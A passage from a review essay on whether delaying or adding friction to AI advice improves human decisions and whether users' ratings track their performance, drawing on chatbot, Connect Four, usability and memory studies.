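Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people play city councillors. A company had contaminated the town's water, and they had to decide whether to accept its offer to deal with the problem in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They were given seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some had 10 minutes, which pilot studies had shown to be too short, and others had 30. A GPT-4o chatbot that could draw on all seven documents was available for the first third of the time, the final third, the whole time, or not at all.

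Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source could be trusted, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition. These are the average scores, adjusted for participants' prior attitudes and habits:

| Time allowed | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in final third | No chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
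| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who could use the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it with just over three minutes left. In the late group, 38% couldn't use it effectively.

With 30 minutes the pattern reversed. No two groups differed significantly in their essay scores, but the effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on how much time people had. A rough calculation from the published averages also supports the reversal. When the two groups that started with the chatbot are pooled and compared with the two that started without it, the difference is about 1.2 points, or nearly three standard errors. Choosing a comparison after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so this is suggestive support for starting alone when there is enough time.

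The most useful comparison is between the early and late groups that had 30 minutes. Both had ten minutes with the chatbot and twenty without it, but the early group had it first and the late group had it last. Zhi and colleagues counted valid arguments that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Compared with people who had only 10 minutes, the late group produced 1.80 more of these arguments and the early group 0.28 more. The early group's small gain, despite twenty minutes alone, looks like anchoring, with people treating the chatbot's points as a complete list.

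But the late group did no better overall than people who never had a chatbot, although the chatbot did make their essays more balanced. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. With 30 minutes, the gap averaged 3.4 in the late group and 4.4 in the group without a chatbot, although both made about the same number of arguments. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the offer until the chatbot became available, and then added points in its favour. So these people didn't stick to their first position as much as the judge-advisor experiments would lead one to expect. This may be partly because adding a counterargument to an essay is easier than admitting that one's diagnosis was wrong.

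After the task, participants rated their own critical thinking, and these ratings barely varied with when they could use the chatbot. Nobody could have learned from the ratings alone that the timing mattered. But participants were rating their own thinking, so we can't tell from these ratings whether they disliked having to wait for the chatbot.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) did ask participants what it was like to work under such a restriction. They had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had a standard chatbot that would write text on request. Another had Engage-to-Unlock, a chatbot that offered guidance from the start but would not write text until an AI classifier found a position and at least one argument for it in the draft. A third group had no AI. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages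 about the same sources without AI help. Half of the passages were flawed.

Engage-to-Unlock is a looser form of judgment-first design than the others because people could discuss the subject with the AI before committing themselves. Even so, people using it copied an average of 27% of their essay word for word from the chatbot, compared with 47% for people using the standard chatbot. They also sent more than twice as many prompts, mostly to the guiding version. Of the 107 people in this group, 98 unlocked the text-writing version, but only 46 of them used it.

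Su and colleagues did not grade the essays for quality, but they found that people in the Engage-to-Unlock group included fewer counterclaims than those with the standard chatbot. This was the only significant difference in the structure of their arguments. Having to state a position may have made people more committed to it, the opposite of what happened in the late group in the water experiment. Or it could be only that the standard chatbot tends to write counterclaims and the Engage-to-Unlock group copied less from the AI.

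The clearest benefit came in the checking task. People who had used Engage-to-Unlock finished it in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 22.2 minutes for the standard chatbot group. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. When people spotted a flaw, those in the Engage-to-Unlock group correctly identified its type 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard chatbot group. But the published percentages imply that both groups spotted only about 49% of the flaws. Counting all flawed passages, including the ones people missed, the Engage-to-Unlock group correctly diagnosed 44% and the standard chatbot group 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

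Stating a position may have made people learn the sources better, so they could check claims about them faster. They had also spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay, and both groups took about 45 minutes in total. Some may have hurried through the second half because they had a rough idea of how long a $30 study should take, although if so, their accuracy didn't suffer noticeably.

People rated Engage-to-Unlock as more effortful than the standard chatbot (5.2 compared with 4.5 on a 7-point scale). The two groups did not differ significantly in frustration, mental demand, time pressure, satisfaction with their essay, sense of control, or willingness to publish the essay under their own name. They also gave nearly identical ratings when asked whether the AI had disrupted their writing (3.2 and 3.1).

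Su and colleagues also tested whether the effects came from stating a position or just from waiting. Each person in a time-matched control group got the text-writing chatbot at the same minute as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written. The control group took 20.3 minutes over the checking task, significantly longer than the Engage-to-Unlock group, which suggests that waiting alone doesn't explain the faster checking. The two groups gave similar effort ratings, so the extra effort may come from delayed access rather than from stating a position.

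That control has two serious weaknesses: the researchers recruited it later, as a separate sample, and did not randomly assign its participants. Differences between it and the Engage-to-Unlock group may therefore reflect who took part. The researchers did randomly assign people to the Engage-to-Unlock and standard chatbot groups.

The control group's access to the text-writing chatbot also didn't match the Engage-to-Unlock group's as intended. Of the control group's 94 members, 34 never received the chatbot before submitting their essays. Twelve finished before their scheduled time, eight had been matched with someone who never unlocked it, and 14 missed it because a faulty timer stopped working after 20 minutes. Su and colleagues kept all of them in the analysis because dropping people with long waits would have biased the group in another way. As a result, 64% of the control group received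 the chatbot, compared with 92% of the Engage-to-Unlock group.

### Accuracy and ratings together

The table shows what happened in each experiment when people answered or started first, compared with having AI help from the start.

| Experiment | Performance | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green and Chen, risk predictions | Marginal gain | None in the summary by Fogliato and colleagues |
| Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, risk predictions | No difference detected | None in the same summary |
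| Vejandla and colleagues, psychiatric risk (three forcing designs) | No reduction in bias | None in the summary in *AI Watchdog* |
| Fogliato and colleagues, dog X-rays | No significant difference (90% and 91%) | Lower for speed and confidence; other differences not significant |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee scans and heart traces | Lower accuracy | Not among the questions they set out to test |
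| Zhi and colleagues, 10 minutes | Worse essays when the chatbot came late | Self-assessed thinking about the same |
| Zhi and colleagues, 30 minutes | Trend towards better essays | Self-assessed thinking about the same |
| Su and colleagues, essay and checking | Same checking accuracy, faster checking | More effort; no measurable loss of satisfaction |

None of these results combines better overall performance with lower satisfaction or a weaker wish to use the tool. The Engage-to-Unlock experiment comes closest, if faster checking counts as better performance and a higher effort rating counts as a worse opinion. The radiologists who answered first gave lower ratings without becoming more accurate. Only the X-ray and Engage-to-Unlock experiments reported both performance and ratings of the AI or the work, and the X-ray experiment had just 19 participants. Few experiments on answering first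 could therefore have shown a trade-off between performance and ratings, and they could easily have missed a modest one.

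## Experiments with waiting, confirmation and critical questions

Designers can also try to make people think without asking for an answer first. A loan officer might have to wait before the AI's recommendation appears, confirm a decision before it takes effect, or answer a question about what the AI has assumed. Because the officer has no earlier answer to defend, these steps may avoid some of the stubbornness that answering first can cause. But they don't guarantee that the officer will think, since the officer can look at a phone during the wait or click "confirm" out of habit.

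### Waiting for the advice

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slowing an algorithm down helped people judge how accurate it was. They questioned whether every tool should respond as fast as possible. Speed makes people happier with a word processor, but a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps decide whether to consider someone for parole.

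*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports online and in-person experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, the in-person participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

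This pattern is better than the one in the 2021 experiment, where forcing probably made people reject some good advice along with the bad. But it concerns a slightly different skill, because someone can learn that an algorithm is generally good without being able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

Pauses had a more uneven effect in the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients, with 30 cases per person. For each case, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high going into a case, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared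 with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then inserted forced pauses when users' trust was very high or very low. The pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. That makes sense if a pause gives people time to find a problem with advice they were about to accept but no new reason to accept advice they distrust. Everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the advice, so the pauses were tested only as an addition to a judgment-first design.

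People don't always mind waiting. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each reply. Each person did three writing or advice tasks with one of these delays. On a 7-point scale, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11) than people who waited 2 seconds (5.76). The 9-second group also found the replies more useful than the 2-second group (6.44 versus 6.19). Neither trust nor any measure of workload, including frustration, differed significantly between the groups.

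However, the wait doesn't seem to have made people think much. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five described using the time themselves, for example to plan their next question. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. If a delay makes the same chatbot look more thoughtful but users don't use the time to think, it could just as easily increase overreliance as reduce it. Park's participants may have used the time better because they already had something to judge, whereas someone waiting for a chatbot to write a slogan has little to do.

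Delay can also reduce trust in a system. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) attributes this to people's belief that prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms. They therefore take a person's effort as a sign of quality, but don't think better of an algorithm's prediction because it took longer. Chatbot users may now think differently, since many services offer a choice between quick answers and slower, more accurate ones. How people rate a delay therefore seems to depend on what they believe the machine is doing during it.

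### Confirming a decision

*When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having people confirm a choice before it takes effect. People played Connect Four against a computer, taking turns to drop discs into a grid and trying to line up four. The game ran on a blockchain, where users normally approve each transaction through a digital wallet. In one version, players had to approve every move in a pop-up window. In the other, software approved the moves automatically. Players rated both versions on a 7-point scale.

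| | With confirmation | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games won (39 players) | 21.2% | 9.5% |
| Average move quality, from 0 to 1 (39 players) | 0.698 | 0.647 |
| Felt they performed better (109 players) | 3.61 | 5.48 |
| Felt more likely to make mistakes (109 players) | 4.77 | 3.63 |
| Often had to switch attention (109 players) | 5.34 | 3.27 |
| Felt frustrated or annoyed (109 players) | 4.54 | 2.57 |

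Players did better with the pop-up, though they rated that design much worse. They also mistakenly thought it was making them play worse, whereas a player could reasonably dislike a pop-up while knowing that it helps.

The performance figures come from only 39 players, who took part in a second round of the experiment. In their first four games, each played two with each version. The difference in wins was about nine games in total and only just reached significance (p = 0.044). The difference in move quality was a little clearer (p = 0.022). In the first round, which assigned a version at random for each game, the 45 players who tried both also won less often and made worse moves without confirmation, but only the difference in move quality was significant.

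The ratings include all 70 players from the first round, so 25 of the 109 people apparently rated both versions without having tried both. Chen and colleagues write that players strongly preferred automatic moves, but none of the four published questions asked which version they preferred.

Players could use the pop-up to cancel a move and choose another, which gives some direct evidence of rethinking. With automatic approval, the original move would have been played. Thirty-five players changed their move a total of 66 times, and average move quality rose from 0.616 to 0.737. The new move was better in 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15.

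But cancellations were too rare to explain much of the overall difference. If each of the 109 players made about ten moves in each of two games with confirmation, the 66 corrections would have raised average move quality by only about 0.004, while the actual difference was about 0.05. Players may have chosen more carefully because they knew they would have to approve the move, or the interruptions may have slowed them down. Chen and colleagues did not measure thinking time, so the cause is unclear.

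The AI in the game also gave no advice. It played the opponent and scored the moves, so players had no recommendations to over-rely on. The experiment suggests that a checkpoint before an irreversible action can improve decisions people have made themselves, but a loan officer about to confirm an AI's recommendation may be less inclined to look for mistakes in it. Four games are also too few to show whether people start clicking through the pop-up without thinking, as they may with warnings in everyday software.

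### Questions about the AI's work

Unlike a wait or a pop-up, a question can point people to a possible weakness. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a meeting. For each task, people saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

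One group answered questions about assumptions. They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A second group answered "what if" questions, in which they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as overreliance when someone accepted work that contained an error.

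Their abstract reports that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, but that users found the "what if" questions more helpful. The detailed results support this only weakly. Overreliance was lowest with the assumption questions and highest with the "what if" questions. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The evidence for the difference may also be weaker than it looks, because the test appears to treat 285 judgments by 95 people as if each came from a different person.

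Helpfulness ratings also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds, and six preferred the assumption questions while four preferred the "what if" questions. There is better evidence of a mismatch between ratings and performance among people who had to answer both kinds. Despite the added friction, they rated the questions as significantly more helpful than people who answered only one kind did, but they were not significantly better at avoiding overreliance.

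In an appendix, accuracy adjusted for differences between people and tasks is 33% with the assumption questions, 52% with no questions and 58% with the "what if" questions. This reverses the order in the main text. The analysis may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, since it also reverses which tasks people found harder. Until someone resolves this, the experiment can't establish that either kind of question is better than none.

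A designer can also leave a gap in an explanation for the user to fill. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* by showing some people only part of the AI's explanation. Ghosh and colleagues list partial explanations among designs that earlier research found to reduce overreliance, but warn that adding explanations to long AI output may overload people.

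### Friction in chatbots and design work

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six kinds of friction. Each of 24 people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six altered chatbots:

- One required prompts of at least 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt.
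- One asked users to draft their own answer before it replied.
- One showed its reply only while the user held down four keys.
- One hid its reply again after 15 seconds.
- One wrote a single sentence at a time.
- One replied only with questions.

All six designs made the task more frustrating and more work than the ordinary chatbot did, but they also gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. Whether users rated them "worse" therefore depends on what they were asked. Most of the designs also helped people remember what they had written. When people later tried to reproduce their paragraphs, they scored an average of 0.38 out of 1 for those written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.78 for those written with the chatbot that only asked questions.

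People who wrote a short paragraph without AI had the highest recall score (0.88) and the strongest sense of ownership. They also took less time on average than people using any of the six altered chatbots. Chen and Gero did not test whether friction improved the writing itself.

The extra effort did not always go into thinking. One person reached the minimum prompt length by adding repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. A third complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". When replies kept disappearing, some people spent their effort on getting the text back. The questions gave some people useful directions to think in, but frustrated one person who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information.

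Reactions varied even more in *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), a study of six designers who used an AI tool to come up with ideas for products that would help students. The tool first worked normally, then hid every second word, then revealed its text one word at a time, and finally replied in cryptic metaphors. One designer compared interpreting the metaphors to a mini-game, and another found them liberating. A third, who always scanned AI text for keywords, hardly noticed the missing words.

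Two designers mostly resisted the friction. One of them had copied the AI's text word for word when the tool worked normally, then rejected every altered version as an obstacle. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. If so, making friction optional would mainly help people who already check the AI's work. But the evidence for this suggestion comes largely from the designer who copied the text. Everyone also used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may partly explain why the other designer gave up on the metaphors.

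In the 2021 experiment, people high in need for cognition copied the AI's errors more often and were the only group to rate forcing significantly lower, which fits the idea that people who rely heavily on the AI also dislike friction. But these people said they enjoyed thinking, whereas Kocaballi and colleagues expect resistance from people who want quick, unambiguous answers.

### Making advice easier to check

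If people fail to check advice because checking is too much work, adding friction may not be the best response. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the cost of engaging with a task against its benefit, often without being aware of it. They can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. In a simplified version of the argument, people check when

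chance that the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of correcting it > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 loan files, the officer would catch half of those errors by checking, and correcting one is worth 30 minutes of the officer's time. Checking is then worth up to three minutes per file (0.2 × 0.5 × 30), so the officer will check the AI's recommendations if it takes two minutes but accept them if it takes five. If the AI is wrong on only five files, checking is worth up to 45 seconds per file.

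On this view, friction works by reducing what people give up when they stop to think. For example, an officer who has to wait 30 seconds anyway can use that time to think. A designer could also make checking quicker, which should reduce overreliance without adding friction.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies in which 731 people in total had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, as in many earlier experiments, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. In harder mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, explanations did reduce it. The reduction was larger when explanations were easier to understand. In a study of 114 people, larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

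A final study of 76 people measured how much money explanations were worth to them. People valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the maze was harder, which were also the conditions in which explanations reduced overreliance most. If this holds outside mazes, a design can be both more effective and more attractive to users.

Explanations also helped more than pauses in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. When people's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which reduced underreliance. When trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance. At best, these explanations improved accuracy by 20%. However, the method depends on measuring users' trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer from behaviour, so a real system might have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

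The 2021 experiment is harder to reconcile with the cost-benefit account. Comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph should have taken only seconds, yet people who saw explanations immediately rarely caught its errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that checking explanations in food tasks like this one takes about as much effort as doing the tasks unaided. But people without AI made that effort and did far better on the same questions. Perhaps the chance of a bonus no longer seemed worth the effort once people could copy an answer from the screen. The account can explain almost any result in this way unless experimenters measure costs and benefits separately, as the 76-person study began to do.

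Mazes also suit the argument unusually well because anyone can check a route by following it. A loan officer can check whether the AI read an applicant's income correctly, but can't tell from any explanation whether the applicant will repay.

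## How often users prefer the design that works better

Each experiment described so far compared only a few designs, so none can show how often people prefer a design that serves them worse. Usability researchers, who study how well people can use software and devices, have collected evidence on this for decades, mostly from products without AI. They have found that people usually, but far from always, prefer the design they do better with.

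Nielsen and Levy (1994) reviewed 57 published studies that measured both how well people performed with a design and what they thought of it. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) summarizes their finding that in about three-quarters of cases, people preferred the design they performed better with. Half would be expected by chance. Across 113 comparisons between two designs for the same task, the correlation between performance and preference was 0.44.

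Nielsen and Levy concluded that anyone who chooses between designs purely on users' opinions has "a reasonably large chance of success", but they urged caution because in many cases people do measurably worse with the system they prefer. Pittas (2002) quotes this passage on a designers' mailing list, in *"Usability Must Die"?*. Designers often repeat the slogan "Don't Listen to Users" from a later article by Nielsen, but Sauro points out in *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* that the article also reports the 0.44 correlation.

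### What a correlation of 0.44 allows

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is +1 if they follow a straight line upwards, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such trend. A positive correlation is compatible with ratings that always mislead about one particular kind of design. Suppose a bank tests three screen layouts, each in a version that shows the AI's advice at once and a version that asks for the loan officer's answer first. In this invented example, officers rate each version from 1 to 7:

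| Layout | Advice at once: rating | Advice at once: correct out of 100 | Answer first: rating | Answer first: correct out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluttered | 3 | 66 | 2 | 70 |
| Average | 4 | 70 | 3 | 74 |
| Clear | 5 | 74 | 4 | 78 |

The average rating is 3.5 and the average score is 72. To get the correlation, multiply each version's distance from the average rating by its distance from the average score. The cluttered layout with advice at once is 0.5 below average on rating and 6 below on score, which gives +3. The six products add up to 10. The squared distances add up to 5.5 for ratings and 88 for scores, so the correlation is:

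10 ÷ √(5.5 × 88) = 10 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.45

The six versions make 15 pairs, four of which involve a tie. In 8 of the other 11 (73%), the higher-rated version is also the more accurate one, which is almost exactly Nielsen and Levy's figure. The three exceptions are the three comparisons between showing advice at once and asking for an answer first. If the bank relied on ratings, it would choose the right layout, because officers like clear layouts and also do better with them, but it would be wrong every time about whether to ask for an answer first.

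Real exceptions may not cluster like this. Some apparent exceptions are probably due to chance. A small study of two equally good designs will often find one slightly ahead, and users will prefer the other about half the time. So where designs really differ, people may prefer the better one more than three-quarters of the time.

### Correlations from raw data

Nielsen and Levy mostly had to rely on the direction of published results, because the original papers gave too little statistical detail. Hornbæk and Law instead asked researchers for their raw data, and obtained usable data for 73 of the 386 suitable papers they had identified from 2003 to 2005. They sorted the measures into effectiveness (such as making few errors), efficiency (such as finishing quickly) and satisfaction (such as preference or ease of use). Higher values were better on every measure.

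| Measures compared | Studies | Average correlation | Studies with a positive correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | 0.25 | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | 0.20 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | 0.16 | 86% |

These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.16 means that differences in effectiveness account for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The 86% is the share of studies in which better results tended to go with higher satisfaction, not how often users preferred the better design. Some of that tendency may come from differences between people, since a skilled participant might do well with every design and enjoy them all. The correlations in the 2021 experiment had the same weakness.

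Hornbæk and Law also report that, in the studies with the most common measures, people made errors about 18% of the time with the designs they didn't prefer and 13% with the ones they did. Preferred designs were also about 20% faster to use. So preference gave useful information about performance, even though the correlations look weak.

The correlation between satisfaction and performance also depends on the timing and wording of the questions. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected data from 90 usability tests, mostly of business software and websites. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.51 with task completion when people rated it right after each task, but only 0.24 when they rated the product once at the end. The correlation with errors weakened from −0.44 to −0.16.

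Sauro and Lewis suspect that people answering at the end also draw on past experience and their opinion of the brand. Their example is a standard questionnaire item, "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing measured preference with nearly the same words, after a block of 13 questions. Answers to this kind of question are only loosely related to performance even with ordinary software, so it is less surprising that they were a poor guide to how people performed when the AI's advice was wrong. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective* (2000) likewise warns that ratings given after using a system may reflect lasting impressions but predict performance poorly.

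Averaging also explains part of the gap between Nielsen and Levy's 0.44 and Hornbæk and Law's lower figures. Nielsen and Levy compared average results for whole designs, which removes a lot of noise, while Hornbæk and Law used individual results wherever they could. In Sauro and Lewis's data, the correlation between satisfaction and task completion was 0.42 for individual attempts but 0.68 for task averages.

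### Displays that users wrongly preferred

Bailey (1993) collected several studies in which users' ratings did not match their performance, and argued that researchers should treat the two separately. Andre and Wickens (1995) titled an article on the problem *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. Some of the most detailed examples come from research for the US Navy on screens that show the positions of ships and aircraft. These screens can show them from directly above, like a map, or from an angle in realistic perspective.

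Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002) report in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control* that users consistently preferred the perspective view. But when people judged which of two places was higher, or how to get from one to the other, they were more accurate with a flat map. They also did better with the map when precisely placing a chain of antennas out of the enemy's line of sight.

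People had some reason to prefer the perspective view, though. They were faster with it when recognising the shape of the terrain or picking the most promising of three routes through it. In the antenna task, they did best with both views side by side, although the benefit was small. Someone who tried the perspective view on a task that suited it could reasonably like it and then wrongly expect it to help with everything else.

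Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, attribute the preference for realistic displays to misplaced faith in people's ability to get information from them. Seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so people expect a lifelike picture to be easy to read. But they underestimate distances in perspective scenes, and the error grows with distance. People judge distances accurately within arm's reach, where their own movements keep confirming their judgments, but they get no such feedback from a picture of a distant ship.

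Users also preferred miniature pictures of ships and aircraft to abstract military symbols, even though they identified the symbols better. Many aircraft look alike, but a designer can make symbols as distinct as needed. The 2005 article suggests that symbols also make it easier to see which way an aircraft is heading, but in the 2002 paper, the pictures worked better for that. The 2005 article, which argues for a general theory, describes the evidence less evenly.

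Smallman and St. John describe an instant-replay tool for people monitoring a busy display who needed to catch up on changes they had missed. It showed recent events at high speed. People did worse with it than with no tool at all, because they missed new changes while replaying old ones, even though many participants and many of the researchers' professional colleagues had expected it to be useful. Participants did far better with a table that listed important changes automatically. In earlier work, that table had improved response times by as much as 80% and cut missed changes to zero, yet users had underestimated how much it would help.

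These examples show that people can prefer the design that works less well, which is a reason to be sceptical of ratings. They don't show that demanding more effort from users makes a design better, because the table of changes saved people work and a flat map doesn't force anyone to stop and think.

### Errors that users don't notice

In the Navy examples, users could see what they liked about a display but not the errors it caused. Someone who misjudges the distance to a ship doesn't see the correct distance next to their estimate. People watching a changing display also overestimated their ability to spot changes, and missing a change gave them no reason to think less of the display.

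An attractive appearance can make users' preferences a poorer guide to which design works better. Research Collective, a consultancy that tests how people use products, describes a project in which users unanimously preferred one of two reports of test scores, partly because it looked better, but none of them could correctly explain what it showed. Laws of UX's *Aesthetic-Usability Effect* describes a larger experiment, by Kurosu and Kashimura (1995), in which 252 people rated 26 layouts for a cash machine. Their ratings of a layout's attractiveness correlated more strongly with how easy they thought it was to use than with how easy it actually was.

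People who use ordinary software notice many of their mistakes. If they open the wrong menu, they have to go back, which takes time and is annoying. Hornbæk and Law separate these errors along the way from errors in the final result. Fewer errors along the way correlated with efficiency at 0.44, compared with 0.16 for fewer errors in the result. Sauro and Lewis add that people may not know their final result is wrong, which would weaken the link between such errors and satisfaction.

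Copying bad advice from an AI usually produces an error in the result. A loan officer notices the extra step on a judgment-first screen immediately, but learns only months later, if at all, that an approved loan was bad. If the officer wrongly refuses someone, the bank may never find out that the person would have repaid. The officer's rating will therefore reflect the extra effort much better than any gain in accuracy. Similarly, the Connect Four players who disliked confirming their moves felt they were playing worse when they were playing better.

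Usability researchers also often count speed as performance. About three-quarters of the studies in Hornbæk and Law's sample measured task time. If people dislike a slow design, the study therefore counts as evidence that ratings follow performance. But a designer may deliberately trade speed for accuracy by slowing people down to prevent errors. For both reasons, Nielsen and Levy's figure of three-quarters is probably too optimistic when the choice is between a fast decision aid and one that makes people think.

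### Which results get published

Surprising results are easier to publish, so the literature may make disagreements between preference and performance look more common than they are. Suppose researchers run 100 comparisons, and users prefer the worse design in 25 of them. If 80% of those 25 results are published but only 40% of the other 75 are, readers will see 20 disagreements and 30 agreements, a disagreement rate of 40% instead of the actual 25%.

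Selection could make Nielsen and Levy's sample of published studies overstate agreement between performance and preference as easily as understate it. Researchers often test a new interface they built themselves, and a paper is more persuasive if people both did better with the new interface and liked it more.

Hornbæk and Law's approach avoids part of the problem. Most papers don't report correlations between ratings and performance, so the size of these correlations probably had little effect on whether a paper was published. But researchers shared usable data for only 19% of the suitable papers, and those studies may not have been typical.

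Sauro and Lewis provide a partial check on publication bias, because they collected the kind of test that companies often run but rarely publish. Satisfaction at the end of a test had a correlation of −0.16 with errors and −0.25 with time, similar in strength to the correlations in Hornbæk and Law's published studies. This is some evidence that publication hasn't badly distorted the average. However, people used only one product in nearly all of these tests, so the results can't show how often people prefer the worse of two.

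The famous exceptions call for more caution than the averages. Much of the evidence for naive realism comes from one research programme, and Smallman and St. John selected its results to illustrate a theory. We can't estimate from those results how often realistic displays mislead people, because they don't include a fair sample of cases in which users were right to like a realistic display.

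## Laboratory studies of why easy study feels better

Memory experiments can help explain why users sometimes prefer the worse of two designs. In some, people who had an easier time studying expected to remember more but remembered less.

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read, follow or recall, and people use it to judge how well they have learned something. That is often sensible, because well-known facts usually come to mind more easily. But a page can feel easy just because someone read it two minutes ago.

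### Access now and memory later

Much of this research draws on a theory by Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) distinguishes performance, which a teacher can observe during a lesson, from learning, a lasting change in knowledge or skill that the teacher can only infer.

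In the theory, every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily someone can recall it now, given the cues around them. Storage strength is how well they have learned it, which depends on its connections to other things they know. A hotel guest's room number has high retrieval strength and low storage strength, while the address of a childhood home may be the reverse. Only retrieval strength affects current performance, but storage strength slows forgetting and speeds up relearning. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing desirable difficulties into practice and instruction*, assume that people never lose storage strength, so forgetting is only a loss of access.

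The less obvious part of the theory is how the two strengths interact. According to Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, the easier a memory is to access when someone reviews it, the less storage strength the review adds. Here is an invented version of that rule, in which *R* is retrieval strength on a scale from 0 to 1:

storage strength gained = 10 × (1 − *R*)

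Suppose a new loan officer is learning the bank's lending rules. Rereading a rule immediately, when *R* is 0.9, adds 1 point, while rereading it the next day, when *R* has fallen to 0.4, adds 6. The later review feels worse, even though it adds more, because the officer has half forgotten the rule. The formula can't hold all the way down to zero, because someone who has completely forgotten a rule can't retrieve it.

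People who mistake retrieval strength for storage strength will therefore tend to prefer worse ways of studying. A desirable difficulty is a condition that makes practice harder or slower but improves later memory or transfer, the use of what one has learned in a new situation. The best-known example is spacing, or spreading study sessions over time. Bjork and Bjork call its benefit one of the most general and robust effects in the history of research on learning. Students who study everything in one night can still do well the next morning, but Kaminske tells students in *Unwanted Ease* that cramming works "only in the short-term".

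Researchers can't measure storage strength directly, so they infer it from how much people remember after a delay or how quickly they relearn. They can then easily explain any delayed benefit after the fact by saying that storage strength must have increased, so the experiments are more convincing than the theory.

### Rereading a passage or recalling it

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 students learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. Some spent four periods reading it. Others spent three periods reading and one taking a test, or one period reading and three taking tests. On each test, they wrote down everything they could remember and got no feedback. All the students then rated how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took a final test after five minutes, and the other half took it a week later.

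| | Four reading periods | Three reading periods, one test | One reading period, three tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected memory after a week (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Recalled after 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Recalled after a week | 40% | 56% | 61% |
| How interesting the passage was (1–7) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

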